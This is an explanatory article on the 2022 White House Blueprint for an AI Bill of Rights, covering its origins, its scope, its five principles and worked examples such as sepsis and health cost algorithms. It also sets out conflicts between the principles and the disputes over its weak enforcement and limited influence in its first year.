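# The White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Its Five Principles

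## How the Blueprint came to be written and what kind of document it is

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a 73-page white paper on how governments and companies should design and use automated systems that affect people's lives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published it on 4 October 2022, under President Joe Biden. OSTP advises the US president on science and technology and has no power to regulate. The five principles are safe and effective systems; protection against algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback (a way to opt out of a system, or to reach a person when it fails).

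Each principle takes up about a paragraph. Most of the remaining pages are a technical companion, which gives the harms behind each principle, the practices the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) expects, and some existing examples. On the day of release, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, described how different readers might use the text. Project managers developing new AI products could use it as a checklist, policymakers could write its measures into law, and parents could use it as a set of questions to ask a school. None of them has to follow it. The text is still available in the Biden White House archive, where a banner on the OSTP page marks it as historical material.

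### From a magazine article to a white paper

The project became public on 8 October 2021, when Wired published *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, an opinion article by OSTP's director, Eric Lander, and its deputy director for science and society, Alondra Nelson. Lander and Nelson (2021) listed failures that had already hurt people. Facial recognition had led to wrongful arrests. Hiring tools had rejected qualified applicants who did not resemble existing staff, and health care algorithms had understated the severity of kidney disease in Black patients, which kept some of them from transplants. Lander and Nelson argued that Americans had adopted their first Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed another to guard against powerful technologies.

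Lander and Nelson suggested four possible rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights, to be free of AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias, to be free of pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have meaningful recourse after harm. To enforce these rights, they suggested that the federal government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect them, it could require its contractors to use compliant technology, or lawmakers and regulators could fill the gaps with new rules. States might do the same. The Blueprint that OSTP published a year later does not require anyone to respect these rights or adopt these enforcement measures.

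The consultation started on the day of the article with a request for information, a formal invitation to submit written evidence. The request covered biometrics, meaning technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices, movements or heart rates. In November, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021) announced two online listening sessions on biometrics and six public panels on wider subjects: consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. Each panel had an outside co-host, such as the Mozilla Foundation or the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

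OSTP received 130 written responses, and more than 300 people attended the listening sessions. The respondents included the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the International Association of Chiefs of Police, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project. Staff also met with companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and with civil rights and labour groups. But the only formal call for written evidence covered biometrics, a much narrower subject than the finished text addresses.

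The four rights in the Wired article already contain most of the outline of the five principles, although OSTP credits the public with a central role in shaping the Blueprint. The clearest addition is the option of refusing an automated system in favour of a human, which is not in the article and which panellists on both equal opportunity and social welfare called for that November. The consultation probably had more effect on the technical companion, which contains the detail.

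The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University were among the Blueprint's co-authors, according to Data & Society's *Celebrating the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Venkatasubramanian worked at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022 and described the drafting in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022), a week after the release. He said that a team worked on the text and that talks with federal agencies ran alongside the public events. The talks took time because people across the government had to be comfortable with the wording. OSTP also tested draft ideas on agencies to see whether the advice was useful to them. Some colleagues in government initially asked why the team was being so negative about technology, and he answered that seat belts do not make cars worse.

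He said that OSTP does not make laws or regulations, and that its staff could not even talk to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers in the room. But the team could go beyond a statement of values and spell out practices, which is why the document has 73 pages instead of five. He also said there were "one or two discussions about the title".

### Which systems it covers

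The Blueprint uses a two-part test to set its scope instead of defining artificial intelligence. It applies to (1) automated systems that (2) could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services.

An "automated system" is anything that uses computation to determine an outcome, make or help with a decision, inform how officials carry out a policy, gather data, or otherwise interact with people. This includes both machine learning and ordinary statistics. The second part of the test covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing, credit and employment; and access to things like health care, financial services and government benefits. Effects on communities count as well as effects on individuals because, as Friedler explained in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House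 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the transcript of a public panel, a system can draw inferences about people who are not in its data from what their friends share or where they live.

The Blueprint judges a system by its effects and not by its technology. Friedler's explanation was that technical choices change too fast for a definition to keep up. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that definitions attract lobbying because the people arguing over them have a stake in the result. OSTP had seen this with its biometrics request, when critics complained that it had not used their definition of the word. Labels are also easy to change. A vendor may call logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method for estimating probabilities, AI in order to sell it, while an agency that would prefer not to discuss it may call it something else. Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow who took part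 in the same interview, added that many of the models with the largest consequences, such as those used in mortgage approval or property appraisal, are far from the cutting edge. He also noted that European Union negotiators had spent more than a year on their AI Act and still had no final definition.

Suppose a welfare office uses a spreadsheet to score benefit claims on income, household size and missed appointments, and rejects every claim below a threshold. The spreadsheet is an automated system because it uses computation to determine an outcome, even though it involves no machine learning. It also meets the second part of the test, since government benefits are on OSTP's list of critical services, so the Blueprint applies. The Blueprint would still apply if a caseworker signed each rejection, because a tool that only helps with a decision also counts. Venkatasubramanian used a similar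 case in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), saying that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same.

The Blueprint does not cover the company that hosts the welfare office's website. OSTP excludes "passive computing infrastructure", meaning intermediary technology that neither influences decisions nor collects data, such as web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching, data storage and cybersecurity. A server failure might well stop people from claiming benefits, but the host makes no decisions about them. A fraud detection program that the office ran on the same server would be covered. Security tools are harder to classify, because OSTP excludes cybersecurity but lists biometric systems for access control among its examples of what the Blueprint should cover.

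A drawback of this approach is that it depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", which OSTP does not define. Its examples run from content moderation and tenant screening to smart home devices, traffic control and the electrical grid, so the test excludes little that affects the public. OSTP addresses this by saying that the effort put into safeguards should match the extent and nature of the possible harm. That is sensible, but the hard question becomes how much of the Blueprint applies to a system, rather than whether it applies.

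### The legal disclaimer

A legal disclaimer on the Blueprint's second page states that the document "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint does not change any statute or regulation, or direct how anyone should interpret one. The public and federal agencies do not have to comply with it, and American diplomats can take a different position in international negotiations. OSTP also warns that a company that adopts all five principles may still be breaking existing law.

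OSTP next states that the principles leave government agencies free to do anything the law already allows, whether in policing, intelligence or national security. It adds that applying the principles, in whole or in part, may be inappropriate when an agency needs a system for its mission, and that some settings, such as school security and automated medical diagnosis, will probably need their own guidance.

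The Blueprint says that police may have to adjust or withhold notice to protect sources and methods, though their agencies remain subject to judicial, privacy and civil liberties oversight. For national security and defence, OSTP points to separate safeguards, chiefly the ethics principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible". These exceptions are in some tension with the appendix, which lists predictive policing, licence plate readers and real-time facial recognition among the systems the Blueprint should cover.

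Under its last clause, the Blueprint creates no right, benefit or defence that anyone could enforce in court against the United States, its officers "or any other person". The quoted phrase also protects private companies.

The constitutional Bill of Rights protects individual liberties against government encroachment, as The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People* (2022) noted while OSTP was still consulting, and courts enforce it. A defendant, for example, can ask a judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search. The Blueprint also addresses private employers, landlords and hospitals, but courts cannot enforce it. It has an exemption for the powers that most worried the framers, those to investigate and punish. Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, made this point at the Brookings Institution panel,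 noting that the Fourth, Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Amendments all restrain those powers.

In Greco's cases, police run a photograph through facial recognition, put the match in a photo array and show the array to a witness. Prosecutors then rely on the witness and never introduce the match at trial, so the defence gets no hearing at which to challenge it. Greco said he could challenge the software if he had a statute. He can cite the Blueprint, and the White House's name may carry some weight, but a judge has no duty to apply it. One of the disputes in the Blueprint's first year was whether a nonbinding text was worth having.

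### Existing law and two ancestors

The Blueprint is non-binding, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) explains that some of the protections it describes are already part of the Constitution or existing statutes. Government searches and surveillance are subject to legal limits and judicial oversight, civil rights laws forbid discrimination, medical devices have to meet safety rules, and certain sectors have their own privacy laws. Other protections would need new laws, or new policies and practices, though OSTP takes no position on pending bills. The Blueprint does not sort its principles into these two groups, so it uses "should" for both legal duties and aspirations. In its definition of algorithmic discrimination, for example, the Blueprint states that such discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances.

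The Blueprint's ideas were not new either, as Friedler said at Brookings. The older of their two main sources is the Fair Information Practice Principles, which go back to a 1973 report on computerised record-keeping by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices* lists the committee's five principles, beginning with a ban on personal data systems whose existence is secret and a way for people to find out what a record contains and how an organisation uses it. The Blueprint's principles on privacy and notice clearly come from these, but OSTP borrowed selectively and extended the approach beyond privacy to discrimination and safety.

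A member of the Brookings audience pointed out that Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 almost immediately after the 1973 report, and urged lawmakers to do the same with the Blueprint.

The other precursor is the White House's *Executive Order 13960*, which President Donald Trump signed on 3 December 2020. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, and this one set out nine principles that agencies "shall adhere" to when they use AI. Among other things, their AI had to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable, regularly monitored and accountable. Each agency had to draw up a yearly inventory of its AI uses, publish it as far as practicable, and fix or retire any application that broke the principles. The order did not apply to defence and national security systems. It also had a clause, nearly identical to the Blueprint's, that ruled out enforceable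 rights, so any pressure to comply had to come from within the executive branch.

OSTP describes the Blueprint as fully consistent with the order, and the Blueprint's disclaimer cites the order as a safeguard that remains in force where the five principles do not apply. The order took its definition of AI from a defence statute and governed only the federal government's own use of AI, whereas the Blueprint also covers private companies and much simpler software. The Blueprint also recommends measures that the order never mentioned, such as testing for disparities between demographic groups and providing a human alternative for the person affected.

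Although the inventory requirement was binding, Engler told Hendrix that agencies had complied with it only very sparsely, with entries that left out who had built a system, what outcome it predicted and whom to contact about an error. Venkatasubramanian thought ignorance was part of the problem. Many systems sit so deep inside large agencies that officials often do not know whether they are using AI, and a loose definition of AI lets them leave a system off the list.

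## What the five principles ask of automated systems

The Blueprint phrases each principle as a promise to the reader, and the technical companion lists what those who build or use a system should do to keep that promise. Most of these tasks are procedural because OSTP left exact standards, such as how accurate a system must be, to later work in each sector.

### Safe and effective systems

The first principle is that people should be protected from systems that are dangerous or do not work. Developers should consult the people a system will affect while the design can still change, and reconsider the system in light of what they hear. They should then test it in conditions as close as possible to real use, and each new site may need its own test. According to the archived White House page on this principle, a system should perform at least as well as people did under the procedure it replaces,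 both before launch and for as long as it runs. Researchers, journalists and auditors should have access that a company cannot withdraw without good reason. If the results are poor, the organisation should be willing not to deploy the system.

One of OSTP's examples of failure is a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, released it in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would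 give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the study found 0.63.

The sepsis model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. This last figure matters most for OSTP's comparison with human performance, because an alert adds little when the doctor has already acted.

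Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. This is a problem for the Blueprint because a hospital could test the model conscientiously against Epic's definition and still overestimate its performance. Results also vary by site, with external tests of the first version producing AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

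Epic released a second version in November 2022, a month after the Blueprint, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. False alarms are still common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, which supports OSTP's advice to test locally. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

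Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did roughly what OSTP recommends when it ran the new version for five months without showing doctors the scores, before considering whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used in training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis.

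### Algorithmic discrimination protections

OSTP defines algorithmic discrimination as occurring when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The definition does not require intent. One of OSTP's examples is a model that more than 500 universities used to predict which students would drop out. The model used race as a direct input, and Black students were up to four times as likely as otherwise similar white students to be labelled high-risk.

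A system that leaves out race can still discriminate, because a proxy such as a postcode can stand in for it. Developers should check their data for proxies for demographic traits and remove them, or at least keep them from carrying undue weight. They should also assess disparities before launch and again during use. If one group does worse, they should compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If no adequate fix exists, they should reconsider using the system. The organisation should report the results and any remaining disparities in an algorithmic impact assessment, and publish it whenever possible.

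The Blueprint goes beyond existing discrimination law, as OSTP acknowledges. It calls for protection even where no specific legal protection is clearly established, and for equity assessments that cover people in rural areas and people in persistent poverty as well as groups such as racial minorities.

OSTP asks for "a broad set of measures" of disparity but does not say which should prevail when they conflict. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024), which Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, is a guide to the technical methods behind each principle. It gives the example of a company filling four managerial jobs from applicants split equally among four age groups. Demographic parity, which compares selection rates, requires one hire from each group. But if half of the qualified applicants belong to one group, equality of opportunity, which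 compares selection rates among qualified applicants, requires two hires from that group, so the company cannot satisfy both measures.

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still produce different decisions on the same person's loan application, and researchers have no settled way to decide which model is fairer. The Blueprint leaves such choices open, as do other AI ethics documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2019 review of 84 such documents that found broad agreement on principles such as fairness and privacy but not on how to put any of them into practice.

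### Data privacy

OSTP considers the usual terms of service, which people click through without reading, inadequate for protecting privacy. An organisation should collect only the data it needs for a specific goal, set a time limit for keeping it, and reassess the risks before using it for anything else. Consent should cover a particular use, period and recipient, and the organisation should ask again if any of these changes. People should be able to withdraw consent later and, as far as possible, to refuse it without penalty.

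The rules are stricter in sensitive domains such as health and employment. Any use of sensitive data that might limit someone's rights or opportunities should first go through an ethics review, and companies should not sell the data. OSTP gives the example of breathing machines for sleep apnoea that sent usage data to patients' insurers without the patients' knowledge. The insurers could then refuse to pay for the device.

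The technical companion also rules out continuous surveillance in physical and digital workplaces, public educational institutions and public accommodations (businesses and facilities open to the public). This is one of the Blueprint's firmest statements, but OSTP is not entirely consistent about it. Under the next principle, it cites as an example a California law that requires warehouses to give workers written notice of their quotas, which employers often track with algorithmic monitoring. The notice makes the quotas more transparent but does not end the monitoring.

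Deletion is the hardest request to meet technically. When someone withdraws consent, the organisation should remove their data from its files and from any machine learning model derived from the data. Training spreads each record's influence across the model's internal numbers rather than storing the record in one place. The reliable way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it, which can be far too expensive to do for every request. Machine unlearning methods try to approximate this at a lower cost. In 2024, Oesterling and colleagues found that these methods had theoretical guarantees for only a few types of model, and often not for large neural networks. Deleting only the original file is not enough, since researchers have extracted addresses and phone numbers from generative models.

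### Notice and explanation

People cannot easily contest a decision if they do not know that software contributed to it. OSTP describes a lawyer whose client, an older person with disabilities, had lost Medicaid-funded home care. The lawyer could not find out why until a court witness mentioned that the state had adopted a new algorithm.

Under the fourth principle, an organisation should tell people about a system before or while it affects them, and name who designed it and who uses it. The organisation should explain a decision when it is made or soon after, and tell people about important changes to the system. The explanation should suit its purpose, because someone who wants to appeal needs different information from an expert checking the whole system.

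For high-risk settings, OSTP goes much further, stating that "only fully transparent models should be used". It wants people to be able to explain a system's full behavior in advance and does not accept an interpretation produced after the decision. The fifth principle repeats this requirement for sensitive domains, including employment, education and health. Read literally, the requirement would exclude most neural networks from courts, hiring and hospitals.

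There is a reasonable case for such a strict rule. Oesterling and colleagues explain that the usual methods for interpreting a complex model build a simpler approximation of it, which can misrepresent what the model does. People can also deliberately fool these methods. The methods are hard to check because researchers often do not know which factors drove a prediction. Language models can describe their reasoning, but it was unclear in 2024 whether these descriptions matched the models' internal workings.

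However, simple models can be less accurate, as with the sepsis model. Its first version used logistic regression, which experts can read as a list of weighted factors. The second combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, but Wong, Currey and colleagues found that it did better on every measure at all four health systems. Epic also changed other aspects of the model and the hospitals tuned it locally, so the more complex method may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a strict reading of the Blueprint would favour the version that missed more patients. The first version was also proprietary, so its simple method was not enough to let outsiders inspect it.

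US credit law is less restrictive. Lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty. They can use any model as long as they can give those reasons.

### Human alternatives, consideration and fallback

Under the last principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person, "where appropriate". OSTP defines this by what people can reasonably expect in the context, which leaves much open to dispute. For example, a company that has never offered a human option might argue that its customers do not expect one.

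Someone affected by an automated decision should be able to appeal to a person who can promptly reconsider and overrule it. If the reviewer overrules the decision, the organisation should correct the result throughout its systems, undo the consequences and take steps to prevent the same error. In sensitive domains, software should not intervene directly in high-risk matters such as sentencing or medical care unless a person has considered the case.

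There is some evidence that the public wants a human alternative to automated decisions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios. This preference does not show that people make better decisions, and a human reviewer is useful only if willing to disagree with the software.

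Human reviewers may defer to a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias. Oesterling and colleagues cite research in which explanations, even misleading ones, raised users' trust in a system almost tenfold. OSTP calls for regular training in how to interpret the system and resist automation bias, and for continuing assessment of whether human involvement improves the results. In one of OSTP's own examples, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's and denied her pain relief. Even after she found out what had gone wrong, the doctors were afraid to override the system. Training would probably not have been enough, because they needed clear authority to do so more than instruction in automation bias.

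### One algorithm under all five principles

Many American health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to predict each patient's medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

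At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because they generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. In a simulation, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

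An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Since cost was a poor measure of medical need, a more useful safeguard is the first principle's check that the predicted outcome is a valid measure of what the system is for.

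The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from the choice of target, so a search for proxies among the inputs might have missed it. A disparity assessment would have found the bias only if it compared patients' health as well as their costs. Comparing alternative models would also have helped. In the researchers' own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the supplier on a version that combined costs and flare-ups, which reduced the bias by more than 80%.

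The privacy principle is harder to apply. OSTP wants data that an insurer receives for payment to be used only for payment, so using claims to allocate extra care might need separate consent. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by linking the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which are more sensitive than billing records. Under the fourth principle, doctors and patients would have received clear notice that the score predicted spending, and some might have asked why it did.

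Human review was already in place, but it made little difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the places at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of risk would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%. The doctors' review did not correct most of the bias, though this does not prove that they deferred to the score, since administrative rules also affected enrolment.

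### Where the principles conflict

The researchers could measure this bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. A disparity assessment needs demographic data, but under the privacy principle, organisations should collect as little data as they can. OSTP proposes keeping the demographic data separate from the data the system uses, adding privacy protections and, in some cases, testing only a sample of people.

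Separate storage prevents the system from using the data, but somebody still has to collect it. Sampling reduces the amount collected, but it works badly for small groups. The Massachusetts sepsis study by Dutta and colleagues included 198,494 hospital visits, but only 36 sepsis cases among patients in the "multiracial or other" category, even under the definition that produced the most cases. A 5% sample would contain about two of them. Race was unknown for 13.9% of visits.

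Oesterling and colleagues describe several other conflicts. If many people from one group delete their data, the model may become less fair to that group. Deletion can also make earlier explanations of the model's decisions inaccurate. Detailed explanations can help an attacker reconstruct a model and recover information about the people in its training data. Making a model fairer often requires making it more complex, which makes it harder to meet the demand for transparent models in high-risk settings. A system that passes uncertain cases to a person may make fewer errors overall but widen disparities between groups.

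Privacy techniques can also cause unfairness. Differential privacy adds random noise during training or to a model's outputs so that an outsider cannot tell whether a person's data was used. Bosri and colleagues note that this can reduce accuracy more for minority groups than for others.

OSTP describes the principles as overlapping but does not rank them. Oesterling and colleagues suggest testing for conflicts and reporting them openly, so that people can decide whether to use a system or ask for a human. A fixed ranking would probably not satisfy the public. Participants in a study by Bosri and colleagues made different trade-offs in different scenarios, and were sometimes willing to accept bias or a loss of privacy to get an outcome they wanted.

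## The first year: three disputes and a test of influence

Few of the Blueprint's first critics discussed how its principles might conflict. Civil liberties groups and journalists doubted that a nonbinding document would change much, while business groups and Republican lawmakers feared that its effects would go too far. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, public attention moved to generative AI, which OSTP had barely mentioned.

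### The complaint that it was toothless

On the day of the release, Khari Johnson, a senior writer at Wired, called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech", which could ignore it. According to Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* (2022), Johnson thought it would matter only if it changed how government agencies buy and use AI, or helped parents, workers and policymakers ask tough questions. Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* also complained that it lacked meaningful enforcement.

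Civil liberties groups were more welcoming. In EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), executive director Alan Butler called the Blueprint "a significant step" and urged the administration to put its principles into practice, including in the federal government's own systems. ReNika Moore, director of the Racial Justice Program at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also praised it. Her main objection was to the latitude it gives police and security agencies. The ACLU wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs", because the harms in law enforcement and national security are well documented, fall hardest on marginalised groups and can deprive people of their liberty.

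Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* described this exemption as perhaps the blueprint's greatest limitation. It suggested that OSTP write an addendum for the federal bodies that use such tools, including the Capitol police, airport security and border officers. It also doubted that companies would regulate themselves when many of them profit from keeping their algorithms opaque, and concluded that legislation might be the only way to enforce the rights. *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023), an academic commentary, called the blueprint promising but flawed and also said it would need legislation to work in the private sector.

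The administration replied that federal agencies already had legal powers and would use them. Senior officials told reporters they expected enforcement sector by sector, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*. The Department of Health and Human Services would deal with AI in health care, for example, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development with discrimination in house prices.

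### What the agencies had to show

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022) listed agency actions to accompany the Blueprint's release, some of which were already complete. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department had issued guidance on hiring algorithms and disability in May 2022, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must explain rejections. The Labor Department published a guide to what the Blueprint meant for workers.

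Other actions were still under way. Health and Human Services had proposed a rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms, and the Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance. The rest were promises of guidance on tenant screening, recommendations on AI in teaching, a nondiscrimination standard for software that estimates home values, and a new policy on how the government buys AI.

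Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer called these commitments "only a down payment" on the principles. The list supports the claim that agencies had powers of their own, but it is weaker evidence that the Blueprint added anything, because much of the work came before it was published.

In Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, published seven weeks after the release, fellow Alex Engler reviewed the agencies' work. He thought the "toothless" criticism missed the point, because OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth" and any real enforcement would come from the agencies. He found significant progress on commercial surveillance, hiring, credit, health care, educational technology and property valuation. He also told VentureBeat, for *3 things the AI Bill of Rights does*, that OSTP had invited some of the disappointment with a "large flashy announcement".

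Engler preferred separate rules for each sector over a single law like the European Union's AI Act. His best example was a property appraisal plan led by the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Automated valuation models make larger errors in predominantly Black neighbourhoods, and the plan called for regulating them as part of a wider problem with appraisals. An agency that works this way can hire data scientists and learn from one problem before it takes on the next. The drawback is that a problem gets no attention unless an agency chooses to work on it.

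Engler found several gaps in what federal agencies had done. The Education Department had announced nothing on the algorithms that determine what many students pay for college. The Labor Department's only project on workplace surveillance concerned workers trying to organise unions, and the federal workplace safety agency had no role, although OSTP had warned that surveillance can harm mental health. The largest gap was in law enforcement, where the administration highlighted no new standards for police use of AI and nobody from the field spoke at the launch.

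Engler also had evidence that agencies can ignore binding instructions. In December 2020 the White House Office of Management and Budget had directed agencies to document how their regulatory powers might apply to AI. At least seven departments did not respond. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. Only Health and Human Services gave a meaningful answer, which covered 12 statutes. The Biden administration did not press the others. Even with a stronger legal status, the Blueprint would therefore have needed someone in the White House to follow up, and Engler found no clear plan for that in the text.

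### Who followed the Blueprint?

A year after the Blueprint's release, three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University began searching the public records of 15 federal departments for signs of its influence. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) found that only five departments had mentioned it by name in any public document: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work since October 2022 that matched at least one of the five principles, but the researchers found it difficult to connect any of this work with the Blueprint.

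Much of the departments' work on AI had begun before the Blueprint. Health and Human Services published an AI strategy in January 2021, partly in response to President Trump's executive orders, and a guide to trustworthy AI that September. The Energy Department released its own guide to managing AI risks two months before the Blueprint. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 under its plan to comply with Executive Order 13960. Lage and colleagues thought that such orders, along with public concern after ChatGPT, had probably done more than the Blueprint to get departments to act.

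In its fact sheet, the White House credited nine of the 15 departments with actions that advanced the Blueprint or set an example, but by the researchers' count only three of the nine (Commerce, Labor and Veterans Affairs) ever named the Blueprint in a public document. However, one of the announced actions was the Education Department's report on AI in teaching, which appeared in May 2023. Lage and colleagues treat the report as matching the principles without a proven link to the Blueprint, but the White House's announcement is at least weak evidence of one.

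One limit of the study is that officials can take advice without citing it, and public records would not show this. The researchers say a proper test would need extensive interviews and a closer look at the offices within each department. It would also need to cover independent agencies. Their omission is serious because three of the six areas of progress in Engler's review came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, none of which belongs to a department.

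The count is also inconsistent. If 12 of 15 departments did matching work, three did not, but a footnote names only Interior and Transportation as exceptions, and the conclusion calls Transportation the "lone laggard". This does not affect the finding that few departments mentioned the Blueprint. Lage and colleagues conclude that its impact on departments seems to have been "limited to non-existent", but the evidence supports "limited" better than "non-existent", because finding few traces of influence does not show that there was none.

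By the summer of 2023, civil liberties groups wanted something stronger than the Blueprint. The ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023) was a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris about a binding order, which President Biden signed that October.

### Business objections and the NIST framework

Industry was divided. BSA (2022), which represents software companies, applauded the Blueprint, and OSTP reprinted its statement in the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022), a collection of favourable reactions. But Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, called the Blueprint "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights".

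Castro (2022) argued in *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong* that Americans need no special rules or guidelines for algorithms because laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance apply whether or not a business uses AI. The administration partly agreed, but in its fact sheet it recommended using the Blueprint to fill the gaps in existing law.

Castro's argument is strongest for discrimination in areas such as lending, where the law covers the outcome no matter how the lender reached it. It is weaker for steps that should come before any harm, such as pre-deployment testing, and for people who do not know that software helped decide their case. Castro cited the Fourth Amendment as an existing safeguard, but it did not get Jerome Greco's clients a hearing on the facial recognition software.

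The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, was more worried about what the Blueprint might become. On the day of the release, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022) warned about what would happen if policymakers turned some of the recommendations into rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* (2022), addressed to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, gave more specific objections:

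- OSTP had not consulted openly enough, and its only formal request for information was about biometrics.
- The definition of an automated system was "extremely broad", and the words "include, but are not limited to" made it uncertain as well.
- Independent evaluations were pointless while auditors had no common standards for AI.
- Data privacy and AI were separate issues, and OSTP had conflated them.

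The complaint about the request for information is accurate. The definition was deliberately broad. An open-ended definition does limited harm in a voluntary guide but could cause real problems in a contract or regulation, so the strength of the objection to its breadth depends on whether the guidance becomes binding.

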